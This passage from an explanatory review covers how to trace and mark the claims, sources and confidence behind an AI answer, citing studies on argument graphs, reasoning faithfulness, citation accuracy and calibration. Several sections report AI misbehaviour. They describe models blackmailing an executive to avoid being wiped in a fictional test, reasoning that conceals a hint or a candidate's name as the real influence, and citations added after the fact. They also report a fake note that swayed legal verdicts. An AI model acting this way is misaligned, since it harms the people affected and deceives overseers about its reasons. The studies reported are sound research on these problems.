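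*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case where three AI agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test gives each agent zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the points. Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a result for every possible set of agents, so programs often estimate it from a random sample of the orders in which agents are added. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which scores pieces of text, found one-at-a-time removal reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate.

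Shapley values still don't distinguish joint premises from alternative ones. Two claims each get half the credit whether the conclusion needs both or either would be enough. But if one of the claims is false, the argument fails in the first case and still holds in the second.

A dependency graph that records joint and alternative premises keeps this information, and testing sets of premises then takes much less computation. To break a conclusion, a program has to remove at least one premise from every alternative argument for it. If the car answer gave both the calculation, with its three uncertain premises, and the colleague's report, the program would need to test only three pairs, each combining the report with one of those premises.

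Deleting sources to find out which ones a model itself used has a similar weakness. *Cited but Unused* (2026) found that removing one source often changes little when others contain the same information.

### How well can language models find the structure?

Many systems ask a language model to draw the graph. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) gives GPT-4o a question and a list of claims, and asks it to include dependencies that the text only implies. A system that filters out a doubtful claim can then use the graph to remove the claims that depend on it. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) also asks the model to give each link a confidence score and leave out links that score below 0.3.

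Argument mining means finding premises, conclusions and the links between them in ordinary text. The system by Pirozelli and colleagues does this in stages, using OpenAI's GPT models. It lists the claims, picks the main conclusion and identifies which claims support or attack it, then repeats that last step for each claim it finds. Further stages separate joint premises from alternative ones and look for attacks on an inference.

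The researchers tested the system on 42 short arguments from a textbook whose author had drawn a diagram of each one. It found the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. It got 80.6% of the links right in arguments where the system and the textbook had at least two claims in common. Two annotators rated its separation of joint and alternative premises 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 3.

The system did far worse on longer texts. On student essays it scored 0.4% at finding links, compared with 56% for an earlier system. The score is F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of real links found. Most of the failure came from requiring each claim to begin and end exactly where it does in the reference. When the researchers supplied the claims, the score rose to 23% on the essays and 52% on medical abstracts. The graphs also varied considerably from run to run, so an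 assistant using this method might mark different claims each time.

Dependencies are easier to identify in mathematical solutions because each step normally follows from earlier ones. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) presents PARC, a method that lists the premises of each step. The paper defines these as a minimal set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, so if any one is removed, the step can no longer be verified.

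The researchers compared models' lists with reference lists from OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples of the reference lists by hand and disagreed with 4. In the table, precision is the share of listed premises that were right, and recall is the share of real premises that the model listed.

| Model | Precision, school problems | Recall, school problems | Precision, competition problems | Recall, competition problems |
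|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 94% | 69% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 98% | 70% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 89% | 51% | 82% |

Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall, because an extra premise does little harm when a model is verifying a step. Precision matters more for a visible mark. On the competition problems, about 3 in 10 of the premises that GPT-4o listed were wrong, and marking them could make filler look like claims the conclusion depends on. Also, if either of two earlier steps would be enough, the definition treats each as a minimal set by itself, so a list can include one without showing that the other would also work.

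Giving models only each step's premises helped them find mistakes. GPT-4o classified 80% of steps in the school problems correctly this way, compared with 69% when it was given the whole solution so far. Most models improved, although the smallest Llama did worse on competition problems.

The gain was largest for steps that were valid in themselves but relied on an earlier error. In wrong solutions to the school problems, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these steps when it saw the whole solution and 45% when it saw only the premises. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Intelligence analysts make the same kind of error through "layering".

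Everyday and legal arguments often have no agreed structure to compare a model's answer with, so researchers measure whether models agree with each other. In *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026) gave three open models 1,126 arguments from mathematics, law and everyday debate. The models labelled the main kind of reasoning in each argument as inference from a rule or earlier result, analogy, contradiction or case analysis. The instructions used a deletion test, defining the main kind as the one without which the claim would be "unestablished".

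All three models chose the same label for 79% of the arguments. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.71 overall, 0.75 for mathematics, 0.58 for everyday arguments and 0.55 for law. Alpha can be lower even when models agree just as often, because agreement on a very common label raises it only slightly. The models labeled 94% of everyday arguments "inference", so the label is little help in identifying which claims the conclusion of an everyday argument rests on. The models could also all choose the same wrong label.

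### Proofs that a computer can trace

In formal mathematics, a program can read the dependencies exactly. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A compiled Lean proof contains references to the earlier results it uses. *DAPS* (2026) builds a dependency graph of Mathlib, a large library of Lean proofs, from its compiled files.

Even an exact graph describes only one way of reaching the conclusion. Park points out that an arrow means this proof uses a result, and that another proof of the same theorem might not need it. Counting arrows is also a poor way to measure importance. Adding five intermediate steps between a premise and a conclusion lengthens the chain from one arrow to six, but the conclusion depends on the premise exactly as before.

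*From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) uses such a graph to decide which claims a person should check. Its system, MathEye, prompts a language model for a Lean proof and puts a placeholder in place of each part that fails. It treats a claim as proven if a person confirms it, or if all the premises of at least one argument for it are proven. With this rule, a program can search for the set of claims a person could confirm to complete the proof with the least effort.

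In one proof, the model failed to justify two facts about a function: its value at zero and a formula for an integral. A later step followed from the two together, so MathEye asked only about that step.

The researchers tested MathEye on 30 theorems, many of them from graduate exams, with mathematics students answering its questions. It completed 28 proofs, while five automated systems together completed 9. MathEye asked 187 questions, compared with the 416 it would have taken to ask about every gap, and the students typically spent about three minutes on a theorem. MathEye adds confirmed claims to the proof as assumptions, so a student's mistaken "yes" could leave an error in the proof.

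This is good evidence that tracing which claims a conclusion depends on can save a reader work. But an ordinary answer has no compiled file, so an assistant would first have to build the graph with the less reliable methods that Pirozelli and Mukherjee tested.

### Premises that nobody states

Someone has to think of an unstated premise before anyone can test it. The system by Pirozelli and colleagues prompts a model for plausible missing premises at each link in an argument. One of its test arguments concludes that a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would leave and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The system added the premise that the teacher has to follow the board's wishes. The conclusion no longer follows if teachers at the college decide grades independently.

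Annotators rated the added premises 2.86 out of 3 on average, but the researchers warn that this stage can also produce trivial ones. A list of unstated premises could go on indefinitely. The winter trip, for example, also requires an open road and four sound tyres. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), which proposes dependency graphs for debates between researchers, allows that chains of premises may go on forever and requires only that a graph be useful in a particular debate. For the driver, a useful graph would include the premises about winter consumption and state of charge, because they could easily be wrong, and leave out the tyres.

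Supplying missing premises can also spoil the deletion test. Yu and Zenker consider the argument that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and a wet swimming suit implies swimming. If a checker deletes the second premise and then restores it as an obvious unstated premise, the deletion has no effect. A program should therefore settle its list of unstated premises before it deletes anything.

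### Evidence that adds up

Suppose the man's hair is also plastered down and he is wearing goggles. An observer who knew none of this would put the chance that he has been swimming at 20%. If each of the three clues is four times as likely when he has been swimming as when he hasn't, and the clues are otherwise independent, one clue raises the chance to 50%, two to 80% and all three to 94%.

With a threshold of 75%, no clue is enough by itself, but the conclusion still holds if any one is removed, so the clues fit neither definition neatly. Yu and Zenker note that scholars would normally call such clues alternative premises. Under one of the tests they discuss, however, the clues are joint, because removing any one weakens the conclusion.

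One objection to all tests of whether an argument's premises are joint or alternative is that they work in the wrong order, because a checker has to judge how strong the argument is before deciding how it is structured. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) goes further and says there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given argument's premises are joint or alternative.

An assistant can avoid the dispute by reporting how far confidence falls. It falls from 94% to 80% without the goggles, and to 50% without both the goggles and the hair. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses this idea in its graph, where the numerical strengths of premises and claims affect the strength of the conclusion.

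Whether a fall in probability changes the conclusion depends on how the conclusion is worded. A probability of 80% still justifies "he has probably been swimming" but not "he has almost certainly been swimming." If a mark gave both percentages, readers could decide whether the difference matters to them.

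## Did the model use the reasons and sources that it shows?

The assistant in the electric car example may have settled on "yes" before it did the division, in which case the division supports the answer but didn't produce it. The assistant could also say "yes" because the driver obviously hopes for that answer, even though her hope doesn't support it.

The reasons or sources that a model shows are faithful if they are the ones it used. Researchers can't tell whether they are from a dependency graph, because the graph describes only the text. They have to change something and run the model again, or look inside the model.

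### Resampling one sentence

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of this reasoning affects the final answer. They used a version of DeepSeek R1 with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences.

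An older method stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. By this measure calculations matter most, because the forced answer shifts most after them. But the method overlooks a sentence that starts the model on a path whose result comes much later. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. To test a sentence S, they:

1. keep everything before S and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence T in place of S and then everything that follows
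2. let the model continue 100 times with S left in place
3. discard the continuations from step 1 in which T means much the same as S
4. compare the final answers from the two sets.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(S) = D[answers when a different T replaces S ‖ answers when S stays]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible answer, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of the first divided by the second, then adds up the results. It is 0 when the two sets are identical. Suppose that without S, the model answers "20" 60% of the time and "19" 40% of the time. With S, it answers "20" 10% of the time and "19" 90% of the time. The importance of S is then 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.9) = 0.75.

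In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, and the first of those 20 is a zero that doesn't count. The model was likely to answer 20 until its 13th sentence, where it set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Its chance of answering correctly rose sharply at that point. The forced-answer method missed this rise because the model had not yet calculated anything.

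Across the 20 solutions, sentences where the model made a plan or went back on an earlier step ("Wait...") had more effect than sentences where it recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences, but they often followed almost automatically from the plan.

This kind of importance differs from being load-bearing. In the electric car answer, the conclusion depends on dividing 60 by 20, but the model would probably do that division every time once it had decided to use the official consumption figure. Replacing "I'll use the official figure" with "Wait, the trip is in winter" could turn the "yes" into a "no", even though the original sentence is not a premise of anything.

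Twenty solutions by one model are a small sample. Bogdan and colleagues also tried two measures based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. These correlated only weakly with the resampling results, averaging about 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Removed ideas come back

If a model loses a sentence, it may write the same idea again a few lines later. The final answer then hardly changes and the sentence looks unimportant, even if the idea was decisive. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, corrected for this by counting only the continuations in which nothing similar to S appears at any later point:

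corrected importance(S) = D[answers when nothing like S appears again ‖ answers when S stays]

They also counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stayed away, which they call its resilience.

The researchers applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 cases in which the model decided to blackmail him. The reasoning often included an apparent motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

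Such sentences had almost no effect. They disappeared for good after one to four resamplings, the lowest resilience of any sentence type, and their corrected importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The uncorrected formula had given all sentence types roughly equal importance.

The models' decision about blackmail was much the same without the sentences about self-preservation, although a reader of the reasoning would naturally take self-preservation as the motive. The models may still have had that motive, since it could have operated inside the network without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues don't treat their result as definitive.

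The way researchers edit the reasoning also affects what they find. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. When they inserted sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point, the effects were much larger, and some sentences eliminated the blackmail. A tester who edits a model's reasoning by hand could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

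### Influences that never appear in the text

Reasoning can affect the answer and still leave out what shaped it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue.

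The more of the old reasoning the researchers included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The rise was usually gradual rather than caused by a single sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

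The same thing can happen in hiring. Macar and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using identical résumés with names that suggested a Black woman or a White man. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. But the name affected which arguments appeared, and on average these differences accounted for 77.5% of its effect on the decision. The argument that the candidate was overqualified, for example, often led to a "no". Marking that argument as a reason the model used would be accurate, because it did influence the decision, but the mark would hide the influence of the name.

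### Naming a law and applying it

Lawyers justify a conclusion by citing the rule it rests on, so a legal answer that names the right rule looks well reasoned. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' verdicts depend on the rule they name. They kept the facts of a case the same and asked about one rule, then about an unrelated one. In their made-up example, prison staff read a prisoner's medical correspondence. The model first decides whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, on private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, on torture.

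The study covered seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and four collections of legal texts, usually with 30 cases per model. The models named the rule they were asked about in 67% to 100% of their answers. The table shows the range across models in how often the verdict changed.

| Texts | What the researchers changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where it should |
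|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31–59% | 21–53% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | "Criminal procedure" to "economic activity" | 30–77% | 33–67% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contract clause to another | 43–50% | 50–67% |
| US court decisions (CaseHOLD) | Name of the cited case to "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% | Not tested |

The last column is the most informative. The same facts can violate both articles or neither, so an unchanged verdict is often correct. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested the models on cases in which the correct verdicts differ. A model that applied the law perfectly would change its verdict in all of these cases, but no model did so in more than about two thirds of them.

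If a model gives the same verdict under two rules that require different ones, it has made a mistake, but it may have considered the rule and misjudged it rather than ignored it. A changed verdict doesn't prove that the model used the rule either, because merely rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts in the human rights cases. Replacing Article 8 with a made-up rule changed 10% to 52% of verdicts, and for two of the five models the made-up rule changed more verdicts than Article 3 did.

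The result for CaseHOLD may be harmless. The models had to choose which of five statements described a court's ruling, and the surrounding text usually gave enough information to do that without the name of the cited case. The Supreme Court test was about an opinion's subject, which isn't a legal authority.

The study shows that naming a rule in an answer is poor evidence that the verdict depends on that rule. The models named the rule almost every time, partly because their instructions required it, whether or not changing the rule changed the verdict. The verdicts also depended on things that should not have affected them. A fake "registry note" telling the model to find a violation changed 19% to 41% of the verdicts in the human rights cases.

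### Citations that come after the answer

Attribution means linking a claim to the source passage said to support it. Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources that agree with it, so their citations can't show where the answer came from. Others retrieve documents first and cite them while writing, so their citations may show which sources the model used, but this isn't guaranteed.

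*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation faithful if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document had a causal effect on the claim. In the paper's example, the question is what the capital of Germany is. One retrieved document says that it is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife.

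A model that learned the answer in training may write "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If it cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the text is the same as if the model had taken the answer from that document. If it cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it, the citation is wrong.

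Since the text can't distinguish the first two cases, Wallat and colleagues devised a probe. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it writes "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an irrelevant passage, in this case one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
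3. The model answers again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites that passage for the same words. Here it cited passages 1 and 2 and the one about Nixon.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated question. The figure was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages that it had cited for something else.

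The abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the probe only shows how often adding a few copied words to a passage can get the model to cite it. It doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. The test was also lenient, because the model could cite several sources for one statement and so add the altered passage without dropping a good one.

### Four words and a control

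Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with stricter rules. Every sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so the altered passage could gain a citation only by replacing another. They used much smaller models, with 7 billion parameters each.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan copied "Heath Ledger plays the" from that answer to the end of a plot summary of an old Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its sources.

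They also added a control that the original probe lacked. The model might cite a passage even without the copied words, so they ran the test without them and subtracted:

rate caused by planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

The main test used retrieved passages that the answer had not cited. The second share is zero by design in this test, because removing the four words restores the original sources. The model then repeats its original answer, since it always chose its most probable next word.

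The control mattered more in a version that used passages the answer already cited for another sentence. With the planted words, the new answer cited these passages somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, it did so in 100% of cases, so a reader who saw only the first figure could wrongly conclude that the planted words caused the citations.

The table shows the results of the main test on four sets of questions. The first column is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the others are for three search agents that other researchers trained from it.

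| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The rates vary so much between question sets that no single figure describes a model. Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether RAGTruth's lower rates are due to its web sources, its longer answers or something else.

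A citation may also have moved because the model was following its instructions clumsily. Its instructions were to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies.

### Rewarding correct answers doesn't fix citations

The three search agents were trained with reinforcement learning. A program compares the final answer with a known correct one, and training strengthens whatever led to a match. One might expect a model that gets better at finding answers in documents to get better at citing them too.

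Khan and Bhuyan found no measurable improvement. Search-R1 and ReSearch did about as well as the original model, and the small differences, which went in both directions, could easily be due to chance. R-Search was slightly worse on all four sets, though only the 3-point drop on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

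This is probably because the reward doesn't depend on citations. An agent that finds the right answer gets the same credit whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one.

The test also gave the agents five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches over several rounds. Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52% of the questions in a set. The agents' citations might be better when they search for themselves.

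### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas the planting probe relies on a model's output. Van Dort and Heuss asked the model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of its internal state from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence without one.

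The decision to cite seems to begin with a match between names. The model carries a signal from its early processing of "Uganda" in the document to the same word in the question. Changing the internal state at that second "Uganda" was enough to make a citation appear or disappear, even though the question's wording stayed the same. Many later parts of the network contribute to the decision, and disrupting just one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour.

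The model's internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited a source, though one would expect it to be decisive if citations reflected where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether the model cites a source may run alongside the one that produces the answer. This would help explain why a few copied words can lead to a citation.

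But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. Llama 3.1 8B is also poor at citing. On harder questions that needed several documents, it cited exactly the right ones only 0.1% of the time. Larger models trained specifically to cite may work differently.

### Does it matter to someone who only wants to check the answer?

A correct citation helps a reader even if the model didn't use the source to produce its answer. If an assistant says that the CUPRA Born covers 221 km in the cold and cites Green NCAP, a driver can check the figure in the test report, whether the model took it from there or produced it from training and found the report afterwards. People often do the same, remembering a fact first and looking up a reference later. The driver needs the report to support the claim, which is a separate question from whether the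 model used it.

Faithfulness matters more when she can't check everything. If she opens two of ten citations, finds them correct and trusts the rest because the answer seems to come from test reports, she is assuming that the model used those reports to reach its answer.

Whether the assistant used a source also matters when the source changes. Suppose a driver gives the assistant a log of her car's consumption, which shows 20 kWh per 100 km. The assistant happens to give the same figure from memory and cites the log, so the citation is correct. In January the log shows 27, but an assistant that doesn't use it may still say 20.

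A model that settles on an answer before it looks for support may also cite only sources that agree with that answer. Each citation could then be correct even though the model left out a test with the opposite result. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal the omission, so the driver would have to search for contrary evidence herself.

Reasons that a model writes after the fact can also be wrong. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* gave models the correct answers to multi-step questions and asked them to explain those answers. The explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even when the same model could answer the question correctly on its own. One common fault was leaving out key facts.

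Claims about a model's own reasons must always be faithful, meaning that the model actually used those reasons. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant as overqualified. She can check whether she once held a more senior post, but that doesn't show whether the same résumé under another name would have got an interview. Someone would have to run the model many times with both names to find out.

An assistant can't easily run such tests on every answer. Resampling each sentence of a 144-sentence solution 100 times means generating more than 14,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues think their approach is better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

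The wording of a mark should therefore make clear whether it describes the argument or the model. A reader can test "The answer depends on this figure" by changing the figure and redoing the calculation, but nothing in the answer lets a reader test "I relied on this figure." Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model could list "model memory" as a source when it hasn't used a document. That would be more honest than adding a citation afterwards, but it is also a claim about how the model reached its answer, so developers would have to test it.

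## How can the support for each claim be measured and stated?

After an assistant identifies the claims its conclusion depends on, it has to tell the reader how well each one is supported. Sometimes the support is a source the reader can open, but often it is only the model's own confidence, which has to be measured differently.

### Do the citations hold up?

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two scores for attribution that researchers still use:

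- Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the world
- Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose an assistant writes four sentences about the CUPRA Born. It gives the battery size with two citations that both state it, and the cold-weather range with one citation that states it. It gives the charging time but cites a page that doesn't mention charging, and it cites nothing for the remark that electric cars are popular. Two of the four sentences are supported, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their sentence, so precision is 75%. Two citations that each cover half of a sentence also count towards precision if together they cover all of it.

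An assistant needs both high recall and high precision, because it could raise recall by attaching dozens of pages to every sentence, or get perfect precision by citing a single page once. Neither score is weighted by importance, so a missing citation for the popularity of electric cars lowers recall as much as a missing citation for the consumption figure.

Liu and his co-authors had people check the citations in answers from four AI search engines in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

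Models have improved since, but their citations still look more reliable than they are. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports by 14 models. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic. But an AI judge found the stated facts in the cited page only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. More searching lowered this rate. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

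These figures depend heavily on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that measured citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues used a strict test. They applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and judged each citation separately, so a claim that needed two sources together could fail when checked against each one.

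AI judges also make mistakes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight models judged a deliberately hard set of citations, 18% of which supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores for recognising support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close to say which judge was best.

A claim without a good citation isn't necessarily invented. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through research systems in which several agents search, take notes and pass them to an "orchestrator" that assembles the report. They distinguish four errors:

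- The agent's input doesn't support the claim.
- The claim relies on notes that had no citation.
- The notes had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the citations the claim needs and lost others.

In Nvidia's AI-Q system, about 85% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its input didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it raw extracts instead of another agent's notes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points.

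### Quotes that a reader can check on the spot

A link to a long document leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. An assistant could instead quote the supporting text next to each claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether models can do this with medical guidelines.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 222 questions that could be answered from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The questions were about facts, patient cases or how to discuss a treatment. Fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question. They had to answer in two or three sentences and follow each claim with a short word-for-word quote.

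A program checked whether each claim had a quote and whether the quote appeared in the cited section. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotes supported every point of the claim. The table gives results for eight of the models as shares of all their claims.

| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quotes fully support the claim | Same, after adding evidence from the sections supplied | Quotes fully support the claim, stricter instruction |
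|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% | 8% |

Most models can copy a quote accurately, but many choose one that doesn't cover the whole claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about taking low-dose aspirin daily "from 12 weeks' gestation". The quote it cited recommended the aspirin but didn't mention 12 weeks.

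Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition. They distinguish it from three ways of overstating a quote: making a recommendation stronger ("must" for "should"), applying it to more people than the source does, and presenting an association as a cause. Across the 14 models, the judge found 3,145 claims that their quotes didn't fully support. Of these, 2,725 (87%) were additions and 420 (13%) were overstatements.

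A longer quote may be enough to fix an addition, but an overstatement stays wrong until the claim itself is changed. The third column of results shows how often a model found the missing evidence for additions when it searched the supplied sections. It found a passage for 92% of Opus 5's additions, so Opus 5 probably took most of these details from the guidelines and quoted too little. A program confirmed that each new passage was genuine, but no second judge checked that it supported the claim. Overstatements may also be harder for a reader to notice, since the quote is on the right subject and differs from the claim only in a word such as "should".

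For the results in the last column, the researchers asked the models for a passage that supports every point of the claim instead of "a SHORT verbatim passage". Support rose for most models, so part of the original shortfall came from the instructions.

Long sentences explain some of the gap between models. More than half of Opus 5's claims with quotes had at least 35 words, and the quotes fully supported only 28% of these. But GPT-5.4's quotes fully supported 72% of its claims of that length.

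Two of the researchers checked 70 verdicts by hand and agreed with the judge on 91% and 89% of them. An alternative judge, Grok 4.3, rated 64% of GPT-5.4's quoted claims as fully supported, compared with 77% from the main judge. The conditions were also favourable, because every question had an answer in the guidelines. A quote can fully support a claim even when the guideline is out of date.

Smaller models have trouble even finding the right passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two open models with 8 and 12 billion parameters to cite both a document and an exact passage in it. They compared three methods. The first only asks for the quote. The second restricts the model, while it is quoting, to words that continue a passage in the document. The third lets the model quote freely, then replaces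 a slightly wrong quote with the most similar passage.

The table shows F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on general, biomedical and expert questions.

| Method | General: document / passage | Biomedical: document / passage | Expert: document / passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a quote | 34 / 13 | 58 / 6 | 56 / 6 |
| Restricting the next word | 75 / 55 | 43 / 17 | 66 / 27 |
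| Matching the quote afterwards | 81 / 62 | 49 / 24 | 54 / 28 |

The model found the right document much more often than the right passage. The scores may be too low because they measure agreement with reference passages, and a different passage could support the claim equally well.

The study also found two citation patterns that would matter for marks. When the models had five biomedical documents, 82% of their citations went to the first two. They cited least when answering yes-or-no questions, often giving the "yes" or "no" with no source. The question about the electric car is a yes-or-no question.

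### Confidence without a source

Without a source, the assistant can still estimate how likely a claim is to be true. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares three methods on one example, in which a user reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answers "appendicitis".

**Token probability.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability. Here "append" had a probability of 0.32, "icit" 0.97 and "is" 0.9999, which average 76%. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses a different average for an answer of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L:

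confidence = exp[(log p₁ + ... + log p_L) ÷ L]

The average probability of the three tokens in "appendicitis" is 68%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 31%, the chance that the model would write this exact word. The method takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities, but many companies don't show them to users. It also measures confidence in the wording. After "append", the rest of the word is nearly certain whether or not the patient has appendicitis, and those later tokens raise the average.

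**Agreement across samples.** The model answered the question 15 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. It said "appendicitis" 10 times, so its confidence was 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. This works without access to probabilities, but the assistant has to generate many extra answers and decide which ones mean the same thing. Also, a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time.

**Asking the model.** The model gave a figure of 60% when prompted to analyse the case and rate its own confidence. The assistant can request a number like this, or it can ask whether the answer is true or false and use the probability of "true", a method called P(True). This takes at most one extra reply. However, the number may be a stock phrase rather than an estimate, and it can change with the wording of the request.

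The same diagnosis therefore gets 76%, 67% or 60%, depending on the method. Researchers choose between the methods by comparing their numbers with the truth on many claims.

### Scoring the numbers

Two common scores are expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. To calculate ECE, you group claims with similar confidence. For each group, you take the gap between the average confidence and the share of claims that are true, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

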